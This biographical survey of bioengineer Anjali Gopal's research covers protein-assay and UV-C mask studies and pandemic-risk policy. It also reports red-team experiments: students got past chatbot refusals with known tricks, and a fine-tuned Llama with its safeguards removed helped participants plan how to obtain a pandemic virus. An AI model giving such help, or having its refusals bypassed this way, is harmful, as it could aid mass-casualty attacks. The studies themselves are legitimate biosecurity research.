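# Anjali Gopal: career and published work on biosecurity and AI risk

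## Training at Berkeley and work on reusing masks during COVID-19

Anjali Gopal is a bioengineer who works on pandemic preparedness and, since 2023, on how much AI models could help someone misuse biology. She has a doctorate in bioengineering from the University of California, Berkeley, and went on to become a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Both facts appear in GCSP's *Ms Anjali Gopal*, an undated profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation. The profile gives no year for the doctorate and mentions no earlier degree, so the dates of her career have to come from what she published and signed:

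- October 2019: Gopal and Herr (2019), in *Multiplexed in-gel microfluidic immunoassays*, ask why a laboratory test for proteins loses its signal. Their affiliations include Berkeley's bioengineering department and its joint graduate program with UC San Francisco.
- January 2021: Su, Grist and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative UV-C dose validation with photochromic indicators for informed N95 emergency decontamination*, measure ultraviolet light on face masks. Gopal is the fourth of five authors.
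- October 2021: Geldert, Balch and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Germicidal Ultraviolet-C Dose Measurement for N95 Respirator Decontamination*, explain how to make such measurements properly. Gopal is the third of six authors.
- 2023: a policy paper on catastrophic pandemics, and an experiment on AI models that anyone can download.
- 2024: a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in AI models, and comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on biological risks from AI. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan signed the comments, Gopal as a research scientist at MIT.

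Her reported next step was a job at the AI company Anthropic.

### Kevin Esvelt's group and SecureBio

Gopal's work at MIT is part of Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's research group at the MIT Media Lab. Esvelt invented CRISPR-based gene drive, a way of making a genetic change spread through a wild species. According to GCSP's *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt*, he and his colleagues publicly described the technique and called for safeguards before they tested it. Much of the group's work is still about evolution and ecosystems. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sculpting Evolution*, it aims to understand why living systems evolve as they do and how to alter them with guidance from interested local communities. In work closer to Gopal's, the group also builds technologies and organisations to defend against pandemics and prevent catastrophic misuse of biotechnology, according to MIT Media Lab's *Applicant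 Information*.

One of those organisations is SecureBio, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Kevin Esvelt*, a profile by the Geneva foundation GESDA, names him as a co-founder. SecureBio argues that advances in biotechnology will quickly increase the number of people who can create and release dangerous pathogens, and that the world is not ready for this. It therefore develops technologies and policy proposals that "delay, detect, and defend", according to its *Securing the future against catastrophic pandemics*.

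SecureBio and Sculpting Evolution have shared projects as well as a founder. The clearest example is the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), an early-warning system for new pathogens. By its own account, NAO began inside Sculpting Evolution in 2021, became a joint project with the newly founded SecureBio in 2022, and later left MIT. GCSP says Gopal's earlier work included using wastewater monitoring and metagenomic sequencing (reading all the genetic material in a sample, without choosing a pathogen to look for) to detect new pandemic threats early. NAO works in this field, but GCSP does not name the project she worked on. The 2024 comments to NIST include links to both SecureBio and Sculpting Evolution beneath the three signatures, so the two were still closely connected that year.

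Gopal and Esvelt both work on dual-use knowledge and tools, which can be used for good or harm. For example, ordinary laboratories depend on made-to-order DNA, but someone could also use it to build a pathogen, so Esvelt's laboratory works on screening the orders. From 2023 Gopal applied the same concern to large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Developers usually give these models safeguards, which are training and filters that make them refuse harmful requests. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, run it and alter it, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset to change the model's behaviour.

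### Why a protein signal fades

The Berkeley work is about measurement and includes none of this. Amy Herr is the last author on all three papers, a position biologists usually give to the head of the laboratory. Gopal therefore probably trained in Herr's group, though GCSP does not name a doctoral supervisor.

The 2019 paper concerns immunoassays, tests that use antibodies to find a protein. The antibodies stick to the protein, and a fluorescent dye shows where they are. Conventional fluorescence microscopes can separate only four to six colours, so anyone looking for a dozen proteins in one sample has to work in rounds, imaging one set of antibodies and stripping it off before adding the next. Stripping is harsh on the sample. Herr's group kept samples at 55–57 °C for an hour or more in SDS, a detergent, and β-mercaptoethanol, which breaks certain bonds within and between proteins.

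The group had seen as much as half of the signal disappear over twelve rounds, even though the sample's own proteins should have stayed in the gel. The gel is water-filled and contains benzophenone, which forms strong (covalent) bonds with nearby proteins under ultraviolet light. Neither the detergent nor the heat should break those bonds. Either protein was leaving the gel, or the antibodies were not binding to it.

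Gopal and Herr separated these two possibilities by attaching dye to the protein itself. They used ribonuclease A, a small enzyme from cow pancreas, and measured how much protein was left by the gel's brightness, without antibodies. They stripped one set of gels 29 times. They kept a second set in a mild buffer at room temperature for the same length of time. They kept a third set dry and scanned it each time to measure how much the laser alone bleached the dye. The stripped gels lost more than half of their brightness in the first five rounds. From about round eleven, they faded no faster than the dry ones.

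Gopal and Herr infer from this that some of the protein never bonded to the benzophenone. In their explanation, weaker forces held this protein to the gel or to other proteins, so the first few rounds washed it out, while the remaining protein stayed in place.

They then tested parts of the stripping treatment separately. After eight rounds, detergent (SDS) alone had reduced brightness by 30.4%, heat alone by 50.5%, and the two together by 61.1%. The full mixture had reduced it by 67.9%, which was not significantly more than detergent and heat together, so the β-mercaptoethanol seems to matter little. Gopal and Herr attribute the loss to both detergent and heat. The evidence for heat looks stronger, because the mild buffer without SDS had reduced brightness by 40.2% over eight rounds, and SDS alone did not reduce it significantly more.

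Proteins with a larger hydrodynamic radius, roughly how large a folded protein is as it moves through water, lost less to washing. Gopal and Herr had expected the losses to depend on mass, because earlier work suggested that heavier proteins bond to benzophenone more completely. Ovalbumin, the heaviest of the three proteins they tried, lost 46.0% by round seven, while the lighter trypsin inhibitor lost 38.2% and ribonuclease A, the lightest, lost 71.4%. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that a wider protein has more surface for benzophenone to bond to. With only three proteins, the losses had a one-in-six chance of matching the order of radius by luck.

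A last experiment used antibodies again. After six rounds of stripping and reprobing, the gels had lost 65.5% of the dyed protein but 81.6% of the antibody signal, so protein loss explains most of the fading but not all of it. Gopal and Herr suspect that the rest is mainly due to old antibody stuck in the pores of the gel, where it gets in the way of new antibody. They had seen the leftover glow increase with each round. They recommend probing for the scarcest proteins first, before early losses push them below the limit of detection, and looking for stripping mixtures that work without SDS or heat.

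### Ultraviolet light on N95 respirators

During COVID-19, the laboratory turned to a more urgent measurement because hospitals were short of N95 respirators and staff had to reuse them. N95s are disposable masks that filter at least 95% of fine test particles. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified three promising ways to decontaminate them. One was ultraviolet-C (UV-C), ultraviolet light between 200 and 280 nanometres, which inactivates viruses mainly by damaging their genetic material.

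Gopal was fourth of five authors on one paper and third of six on the other. By convention, these middle positions go to people who contributed without leading or supervising the work. Her part was smaller than in 2019, when she was first author of two papers. Both mask papers also list N95DECON, a consortium on decontaminating N95 masks, among the authors' affiliations, which connects the team, though not necessarily every author, to the consortium.

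Both papers focus on dose, which is the light's intensity added up over the exposure time, measured in joules per square centimetre (J/cm²). Earlier studies of coronaviruses and influenza viruses had found that a dose of at least 1.0 J/cm² at the mask's surface inactivates at least 99.9% of the virus on most N95 models. This is around a hundred times the dose needed on a hard, smooth surface, because virus can lodge deep in a mask and each layer absorbs and scatters light. Researchers cannot put a sensor inside an intact mask during treatment, so they use the surface dose as a proxy for the dose inside. Reaching 1.0 J/cm² does not guarantee inactivation on every model. Geldert and colleagues cite preliminary work with the COVID-19 virus itself in which some models needed at least 1.5 J/cm².

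The hard part is getting the whole surface to the threshold. Suppose a lamp delivers a steady 0.005 W/cm² to the top of a mask. The top receives 0.005 × 200 = 1.0 J/cm² in 200 seconds, but a steep side that receives a quarter of the light needs 800 seconds to reach the same dose.

A quarter is a realistic figure. Su and colleagues found it on the outside of a mask in the middle of their treatment chamber, and they found much lower doses near the edge. There, the side of a mask facing the corner received about 6% of the dose at the top of the central mask, or 0.06 J/cm² when the top received 1.0 J/cm². With the imaginary lamp described above, that side would need about 56 minutes to reach 1.0 J/cm². By then the top of the central mask would have received about 17 J/cm², and seven such treatments would bring it to 120 J/cm², the dose above which respirators can degrade, according to studies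 that Geldert and colleagues cite. Measuring the empty chamber would not have revealed the problem, because the light there varied only about 2.5-fold. Most of the nearly 20-fold spread came from the shape of the masks, which slope away from the lamp and shade themselves. These figures hold for one chamber and one model of respirator, and Su and colleagues recommend that users map the doses in their own setups.

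Even at a single point, people often get the dose wrong. Geldert and colleagues write that a common mistake is to multiply one reading by the exposure time, although lamps brighten as they warm up and can dim later. Some sensors count visible light or weaker ultraviolet as if it were germicidal. Others have a narrow field of view and miss light that arrives at an angle. Hospital staff who overestimate the dose may leave live virus on the mask. The same can happen when researchers testing how much light kills a virus report too low a dose, because protocols based on that dose will be too weak.

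Su and colleagues' remedy was a cheap one, the colour-changing indicators that hospitals already use to check whether ultraviolet light has reached a surface. These are small and flat, so they fit on the curves of a mask where a bulky electronic meter does not. Users normally judge them by eye. Su and colleagues turned the colour into a number by exposing indicators to known doses, measuring how far the colour had moved from that of an unexposed one (ΔE, a standard measure of colour difference), and fitting a curve. For the better of two commercial products, the curve was

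ΔE = 47.1 × (1 − e^(−dose/80.4))

with the dose in thousandths of a joule per square centimetre. Read backwards, it gives the dose from the colour. Across 23 positions in the chamber the results differed from those of a calibrated meter by 7% on average. The other product was off by 28%, and about a fifth of its colour change came from light that does not kill germs, so the method depends heavily on which indicator one buys.

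The curve also shows the indicator's main weakness. The colour difference is about 34 at 0.1 J/cm² and about 43 at 0.2, but it reaches its ceiling of 47 by 0.5, so an indicator that has received half the required dose looks the same as one that has received all of it. This did not affect the maps of the masks, because short exposures were enough to compare one spot with another. To check a full treatment, Su and colleagues covered the indicator with a filter that blocks most of the light. With the stronger of the two filters they tried, the colour difference is about 14 at 1.0 J/cm² and about 23 at 2.0, and the readings stayed usable up to at least 5.0. A hospital could then use its map to calculate the dose a reference spot in the chamber must receive for the worst-lit surface to reach 1.0 J/cm², and leave a filtered indicator on that spot in every cycle. Su and colleagues present this last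 step as promising but unfinished, because they had yet to establish how the filters age under ultraviolet light and respond to light from the side.

It is unclear how many hospitals could have used it. By January 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration had issued only one limited emergency authorisation for UV-C on N95s, covering one respirator model. CDC guidance on using UV-C alone in a crisis applied only until April 2021, six months before the best-practice paper came out.

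## Joining Esvelt's group and the 2023 paper on catastrophic pandemics

The earliest dated link between Gopal and Esvelt is from November 2022, when GCSP published Esvelt's policy paper *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). In it, Esvelt thanks "A. Gopal" and fourteen other people by name for helpful discussions. Gopal was at MIT by January 2023, when the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security listed her with that affiliation in *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023). The centre had chosen 31 fellows from more than 227 applicants for a part-time programme with three multi-day workshops over the year. William Bradshaw, whom Esvelt also thanks, entered the same class from MIT and became Gopal's co-author that autumn.

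GCSP lists a second fellowship, the Ending Bioweapons Fellowship at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, but gives no year. Her October 2023 biography already lists her as an alumna. She may not have finished by then, though, because the same sentence lists her as an alumna of the Johns Hopkins fellowship, which ran through 2023.

### Looking for new pathogens in wastewater

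Her work on wastewater monitoring is harder to trace. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, the 2021 proposal for the NAO, lists a consortium as its author rather than individuals. Two later papers in the field list Bradshaw as an author but not Gopal, so her contribution to this work is unknown.

The 2023 paper relies on a method from *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*, which proposes sequencing samples of sewage and river water, breaking the results into short fragments, and counting each fragment over time. The fragments of a spreading organism become more common together, so the method can detect a new virus without anyone having symptoms or knowing what the virus looks like. If infections double every week and one fragment in a billion comes from the virus, about a thousand in a billion will come from it ten weeks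 later, while most of the background will have barely changed.

The proposal's best example of early warning is from 2013, when Israel found poliovirus in the sewage of the town of Rahat and vaccinated children before any became paralysed. Israel was looking specifically for polio, so the example shows that sewage can give a useful warning, but not that untargeted sequencing is sensitive enough to do so. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues studied that sensitivity in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, comparing sequencing data from four studies with infection data for a range of human viruses. The work has since grown, and Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026) report on sampling across the United States in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*. NAO is now SecureBio Detection, according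 to SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*.

### Esvelt's case for delay, detection and defence

Esvelt argues that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will be able to get the information they need to start a pandemic alone. He thought that in 2022 they still lacked only the knowledge of which viruses would spread, which well-meaning researchers were trying to find and publish. He wanted to delay this with a treaty against such experiments, insurance for catastrophic accidents, and universal screening of DNA orders. The delay would allow time to build systems that detect any spreading pathogen and stop it from infecting people.

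Many biologists doubted that people could make pathogens that spread better than natural ones. Esvelt responds that gene drive, which he invented, is within reach of individual researchers, who could in principle use it to alter ecosystems on their own. This is a good reason to take the possibility of such pathogens seriously, though a gene drive is very different from a pandemic virus.

### Two ways a pandemic could bring down a society

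*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, published in October 2023, covers the detection and defence parts of this programme. Gopal is first author, followed by Bradshaw, Vaishnav Sunil and Esvelt. The paper does not list individual contributions, but its biographies suggest where some of the expertise came from. Bradshaw studied wastewater monitoring at the MIT Media Lab, and Sunil worked at SecureBio on getting better protective equipment to essential workers. Funding came from the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman and the Open Philanthropy Project, which also supported the Johns Hopkins fellowship.

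One of the paper's two scenarios is a "Wildfire" pandemic, which is fast and visibly lethal. Most people could stay at home for a while, as many did in 2020, but only if others kept providing food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of these workers die or refuse to go to work, some households run out of supplies. People then leave home to find more, which spreads the virus and disrupts the services further. Gopal and colleagues think fear alone could start this spiral, even if the real risk of infection were low.

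Gopal and colleagues write that they do not know how deadly a disease would have to be to keep workers at home. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which killed about 10% of patients, some families tried to stop nurses from going to work, but most healthcare workers carried on. The paper therefore sets its threshold at 20%, twice the SARS fatality rate. This is a guess, and lorry drivers or electricians may not respond as nurses did.

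A "Stealth" pandemic spreads widely with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later. By the time anyone falls seriously ill, most essential workers may already be infected. The authors know of no pathogen in people or animals that fits this description.

### Why vaccines and N95 masks fall short

In their view, vaccines would come too late in either scenario. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people. In a future pandemic, the US government aims to make vaccines widely available to residents within 130 days of sequencing the pathogen. But the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days. A pathogen released in several travel hubs at once would have a head start over Omicron, which began to spread from one place.

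The Omicron comparison fits the Stealth scenario better than Wildfire. Omicron spread among people who had largely gone back to normal life, whereas a disease that killed a fifth of its patients would keep many more people at home. The argument about Wildfire depends more on the workers who cannot stay at home than on the general population.

Most of those workers would have nothing better than an N95, the type of mask Gopal had helped hospitals to reuse. N95s filter less in use than in tests. Gopal and colleagues cite measurements in which the masks blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57–86% when worn loosely.

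In their summary, they go further and predict that N95s "will reliably fail" against these threats. They are less pessimistic in the body of the paper, where they write that wearing one substantially lowers a person's risk and that widespread use would slow an outbreak, though masks alone could not reliably stop a virus as contagious as Omicron. The support for that last point is thin, and the published text still contains an editor's note, in capitals, asking for a citation to an unpublished communication from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

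### Equipment, warning and clean air

The main defence against Wildfire is better protective equipment, which the authors call pandemic-proof PPE, or P4E. They want it to protect wearers as well as a HEPA filter, a fine air filter that they estimate cuts infection risk nearly 10,000-fold. Reusable rubber masks seal more tightly than N95s, but they need individual fitting, and most people who wear tight masks for long periods get headaches or skin reactions. Most P4E would therefore have to blow clean air into a space around the face, so that air leaks out instead of in.

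Powered respirators of this kind already exist, but they are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable. The paper proposes developing one that more than 90% of people can put on without training, wear all day for months, and buy for about $200. It also suggests killing viruses in the incoming air with heat or ultraviolet light, which could allow a smaller and quieter fan. Regulators would need new tests for such a device, because they currently judge respirators by how well the devices filter air.

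P4E would go first to workers who provide food, water, power and law enforcement, then to those who make spare parts and do repairs, and then to healthcare workers. If hospitals closed, everyone who needed urgent care would die, but Gopal and colleagues think society would survive. They don't think it would survive without food or water. They acknowledge that losing healthcare could discourage other workers from taking risks. They also want countries to make the equipment domestically, since trade would probably stop, and to reorganise jobs so that fewer workers share a room.

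The wastewater sequencing is meant to give early warning of a Stealth pandemic. But with nobody in hospital, politicians would have little reason to order costly restrictions, and many people would think the threat was a hoax. Gopal and her co-authors therefore propose recruiting a network of respected scientists and doctors in advance, who would examine the evidence within days and explain it to the public. Military and religious leaders could then help to persuade people who distrust scientists. Meanwhile, researchers would have at least a year before the delayed illness began to look for treatments that could hold it off, much as antiretroviral drugs now hold off AIDS.

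None of this would convince everyone, so Gopal and colleagues also propose changes to buildings. Ultraviolet lamps high on the walls of some American schools in the 1940s helped to suppress tuberculosis and possibly chickenpox, but they were much less effective when the children rode in buses without lamps. A newer option is far-UVC, which is ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 235 nanometres. Proteins absorb it so strongly that little gets past the outer layers of skin and eyes, but viruses are small enough for it to penetrate. At exposure levels allowed in North American workplaces, it can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses within a minute. Together with better ventilation, it would protect people who refuse masks or do not believe in the pandemic. Gopal and colleagues call for more research on the safety of higher intensities, trials of how much transmission the lamps prevent,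 and cheaper ways to make them.

Gopal and her co-authors say that all these preparations would cost a tiny fraction of a country's defence budget. They give no overall costing, and they cite Esvelt's 2022 paper for the claim that modest investments are enough.

### Where the probabilities come from

The paper estimates how likely each scenario is per year. Except for natural outbreaks, all the figures assume that something else has already happened.

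| Origin | What the estimate assumes | Wildfire, per year | Stealth, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Nothing further | 0–0.1% | below 0.01% |
| Accident, estimated from laboratory infections | A weapons laboratory is working with such a pathogen | 0.62–7.9% | 0.12–4.8% |
| Accident, estimated from past weapons programmes | A weapons programme is working with such a pathogen | 1.4–8.6% | 0.28–5.2% |
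| Deliberate release | Credible instructions for making it are public | 1.4–22.2% | 0.28–13.4% |

The bottom row is the most alarming, and it starts from very few people. Gopal and colleagues count between one and four known individuals who wanted to commit mass murder and had, or could easily have acquired, the laboratory skills. The clearest case is a virologist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. They multiply this by two to four to allow for people who would retrain if they knew that a pandemic was within reach, and divide by the 50 years since genetic engineering began:

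(1 to 4) × (2 to 4) ÷ 50 = 0.04 to 0.32 attempts per year

They then assume that 70% of attempts would infect someone, and that one infection would have a 50–99% chance of starting an outbreak:

(0.04 to 0.32) × 0.7 × (0.5 to 0.99) = 1.4% to 22.2% per year

(At one point the appendix gives the top of this range as 28.5%, which is an arithmetic slip.)

The chance that an infection spreads comes from epidemiological models, while the retraining multiplier and the 70% are judgements. If only 7% of attempts succeeded, the range would fall to between 0.14% and 2.2%. But Gopal and her co-authors consider their count of dangerous people too low, because it leaves out people whom the authorities quietly stopped and people who never tried because they lacked a promising method. They do not estimate how likely the instructions are to become public, so the row is not a forecast.

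The accident figures also combine data and judgement. For laboratories, Gopal and her co-authors multiply infection rates from American civilian facilities by five, because they think secret weapons laboratories are probably less safe. For weapons programmes, they count one known accident, a Soviet smallpox outbreak in 1971, and allow for up to two more that might have gone unreported. The estimate for a natural Wildfire pandemic is based on at most one qualifying disease, smallpox, in 4,000 years. These calculations support the claim that people are a likelier source of such a pandemic than nature if someone develops the pathogen, but they are not enough to establish whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20%.

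### Disagreements over skill and secrecy

Formal replies to the paper are hard to find, but it addresses several existing disputes, including one about practical skill. Laboratory work often depends on know-how that people learn from each other rather than from written instructions, so publishing instructions might help an attacker less than Gopal and colleagues assume. They reply that scientists write detailed protocols so that newcomers to a technique can succeed at the first attempt, but concede that experts disagree about how much training virus work takes. Esvelt adds that a typical advance in biotechnology reaches undergraduates within about five years. That is evidence about biotechnology in general, and working with a particular virus could be harder.

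Another dispute concerns research that looks for dangerous animal viruses so that governments can stop them from reaching people. Gopal and colleagues accept that such research might prevent one or more natural pandemics. They oppose publishing the results because a list of dangerous viruses would let an attacker release several at once, which does not happen naturally. Their comparison of the benefits and risks depends largely on an uncertain estimate of the risk of deliberate release.

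Their concern about public information also applies to their own paper. They warn that describing a workable design for a Stealth pathogen could bring it within reach of weapons programmes, partly because scientists would want to test whether the idea works. They give no such design and discuss only consequences and defences, but they still draw attention to the idea. They never directly explain why they thought this was worth the risk. However, they do argue that countries will prepare only if they expect something worse than COVID-19, and that a well-known detection system could deter attackers and make the public more likely to believe a warning. They also expect the idea to become public anyway, since even a non-scientist or a chatbot could suggest it.

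The chatbot is one of several brief references to AI in the paper. Gopal and colleagues expect AI to speed up biological discovery, and they name language models and biological design tools as possible routes to a Wildfire pathogen. They single out chatbots that developers have released openly or not tested adequately for safety. They also see a small benefit in AI tutors for children who have to learn at home during an outbreak. The paper includes no tests of these claims, but Gopal was also an author of a study, released the same month, that cites the paper and reports an experiment on open-weight models.

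## The 2023 experiment on open model weights and pandemic viruses

Four months earlier, in June 2023, Esvelt and four others had described a classroom exercise on whether chatbots could help people without scientific training start a pandemic. Their paper was *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023). Gopal was not an author, but the first author, Emily Soice, later worked with her on the open-weight experiment.

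The exercise was part of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Three small groups of non-scientist students and instructors had one hour with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open models. The chatbots named four viruses that experts worry about and gave advice on obtaining them, with few refusals. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past the refusals, and the third group met none.

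Soice and colleagues conclude that chatbots will make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them. A one-hour classroom exercise is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They acknowledge that the exercise was qualitative, without repeated prompts or detailed records, and that the students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. They also write that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

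They proposed outside testing of new models before release, screening all DNA orders, and removing the most dangerous papers from training data. By their preliminary estimate, this last step would affect less than 1% of papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They had little faith in training models to refuse, and users can also undo that training in open-weight models.

### Seventeen people and two versions of Llama

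Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, wanted to know what would happen if developers released the weights of future models that were more capable and better safeguarded. No such model existed, so they used Meta's Llama-2-70B, the largest model with public weights at the time. They told participants to make their pretended malicious aims obvious, so that even imperfect safeguards would catch the requests. The refusals would stand in for those of a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. They used an altered copy to see what would happen once someone removed the safeguards.

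The team called this copy "Spicy". It was based on Spicyboros, a version of Llama-2 that other developers had fine-tuned to answer anything, at a cost of about $200. Training the original had taken 1,720,320 hours of processor time, according to Meta. Such processors rent in servers of eight for $15–25 an hour, so the same training would cost an outsider about

1,720,320 ÷ 8 × ($15 to $25) = $3.2 million to $5.4 million

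or 16,000 to 27,000 times as much as removing the safeguards. Gopal and her co-authors also spent about $20 on training the altered copy further on virology papers. They report that this made no appreciable difference.

They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants spent one to three hours asking both versions how to obtain and release a historical pandemic virus, and they could search the web for papers that the models mentioned. The team chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity. Based on conversations with specialists, they estimated about a 95% chance that it would fail to spread.

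Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely and sent only openly malicious requests. The original model almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer, though often with a remark about ethics or the law. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful.

The team then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information someone would need. No participant had obtained all of it, though one came very close. The facts and references the models gave were often false, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

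Whenever the participants had missed something, the team questioned the altered model, and it could supply the missing information each time. The team could get everything on the list in less than an hour, but they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, and a novice would not. The original model could provide the same information, although tricking it into doing so took a lot of work. The team sensibly withheld most of the logs and the details of the checklist to avoid helping anyone misuse them, so readers cannot judge what "very close" meant.

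### Gopal's part

The paper has nine authors, nearly all from the two organisations where Esvelt worked. Gopal, Soice, Simon Grimm and Esvelt list both the MIT Media Lab and SecureBio. Lennart Justen and Geetha Jeyapragasan list only the Media Lab, and Nathan Helm-Burger and Tiffany Tzeng list only SecureBio. Benjamin Mueller lists SecureBio and MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence. Esvelt also lists the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland. Asterisks beside the names of Gopal, Helm-Burger and Justen probably mark them as joint first authors.

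According to the paper's contribution statement, Gopal conceived the study with Esvelt, Helm-Burger and Justen, and organised the experiments with Justen and Soice. Soice led the event, which the team called a hackathon, and Helm-Burger tuned the models and kept them running. Esvelt created the checklist and drafted the manuscript, which all nine authors edited and approved. Gopal therefore shares responsibility for the study's design and conclusions.

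### The argument about future models

The paper is mainly about models that did not exist yet. Its argument is roughly this:

1. With its safeguards removed, a 2023 model helped people to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus.
2. Future models will know more and make fewer mistakes.
3. Anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take the weights back.
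4. Some people who would like to cause a pandemic are held back by a lack of this kind of help.
5. Releasing the weights of a capable enough model will therefore make pandemic viruses accessible to more of these people, however good its safeguards were.

The claim about removing safeguards has held up best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault for everyone at once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that fixes to an open-weight model work only if the people who downloaded it install them. It adds that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

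Models have also improved, as Gopal and her co-authors expected. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year the company's Claude models went from scoring below expert virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a SecureBio test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The fourth premise is the weakest, and the hackathon did not test it. Gopal and her colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to build an influenza virus. Gopal and her colleagues worry about people without those skills, but such people may lack much more than information.

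### Making developers pay for catastrophes

Gopal and colleagues write that avoiding the spread of model weights appears necessary to prevent mass harm, but they do not propose a ban on open-weight models. They propose that developers of frontier models should be liable for any catastrophe that results from the spread of their models' weights, whether the developer published the weights, leaked them by accident, or lost them to an employee or a hacker.

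The European Union was then debating its AI Act, and the draft made whoever releases a model liable for foreseeable harm. Gopal and her co-authors thought the original developer would escape this liability. If a terrorist used an altered model, the person who had altered it would be liable, and that person might be anonymous. They preferred the rule for nuclear power, where the owner of a plant pays for accidents regardless of fault.

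Lawmakers would define a catastrophe by deaths or economic damage, for example as some fraction of the toll of COVID-19. Developers would have to insure themselves against foreseeable catastrophes of that size, and would face severe criminal penalties for releasing weights without that insurance. Insurers would charge more for riskier models, so developers would have a reason to pay for thorough outside testing. A model that could not feasibly lead to a catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure.

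Under this approach, lawmakers would not have to decide which models are dangerous. But insurers would need a probability, which is hard to estimate. In Gopal's policy paper that month, the highest estimate for a deliberate "Wildfire" pandemic was about 16 times the lowest. Nor could any insurer pay for another COVID-19. Gopal and colleagues allow for a legal cap on liability, which would make insurance more affordable but leave taxpayers to pay for damage above the cap.

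In the online debate that followed, one critic considered the proposal a ban in practice, arguing that if governments had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would have released almost none of it. Defenders replied that insurance would be cheap for any model that testing showed to be safe, but in 2023 there was no agreed way to test for this.

### The missing comparison with a search engine

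The best-known criticism of the experiment appeared within days on the online forum LessWrong. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that anyone who blames open models for biological risk has to show both that people could not easily get the same information elsewhere and that a lack of information is a significant part of what stops them from making a weapon.

Neither the classroom exercise nor the hackathon included a group with internet access but no chatbot, so neither measured uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without one. The hackathon compared a model that refuses with one that answers, and people unsurprisingly learned more from the second. Gopal and her co-authors write that online sources and scientific papers already contain enough information to map out several feasible routes to the virus.

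They expected this objection and reply in the paper that they never claimed models provide information people could not find elsewhere. They argue that models make that information easier to use by explaining it simply and in one place. Models also help people see quickly whether an idea is feasible, which matters because people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy.

1a3orn responds by rewriting this passage with "Google search" in place of language models. The new version reads just as well, but few people would outlaw search engines because of it. The criticism is fair because, although ease of access can matter, an argument for new laws needs some idea of how much easier a model makes access, and for whom. 1a3orn also asks why the team ran an experiment at all if its conclusion was about models that nobody could test yet.

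The team revised the paper on 1 November 2023, adding the word "future" to the title. Critics had complained that the team trained the model on virology papers and then faulted it for knowing virology. The revision says this extra training had not helped the model. 1a3orn objects that the paper includes no comparison to support this claim, but welcomes one implication if the claim is true. A model that had never learned virology might be safe to release, because training it on a few papers later would not teach it much. That would favour the data filtering that Soice and colleagues had proposed.

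The essay also criticises Open Philanthropy, which funded the hackathon and much of the other research that 1a3orn examined. 1a3orn suggests that the funder either overlooked the lack of control groups or got the results it wanted. A study's funding is a reason to read it carefully, but the missing control group would be a problem regardless of who funded the study.

A co-author of the hackathon paper, speaking only for themselves, replied in the comments that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous. They said the team had discussed one beforehand but decided against it. They also agreed that the paper does not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

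The author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a model is more like an expert tutor than a library. Beginners in a laboratory mostly need someone to tell them which method to use or how to check that a step worked, and they could ask a model instead of a senior student. The author also asked whether sceptics would bet on models having no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years. That is a good question for anyone who expects no added risk, but it does not answer 1a3orn's complaint that nobody had measured the risk.

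### Trials with a control group

Researchers have since run the missing comparison several times, testing people who used a language model against people who used only the internet. In a 2023 RAND experiment, the two groups' plans for biological attacks did not differ significantly. This supports 1a3orn's view of the models available then.

By 2025 the results for planning had changed. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans written with Claude 4 models much higher and found substantially fewer critical errors in them. Anthropic does not publish enough detail for outsiders to check how the scoring worked.

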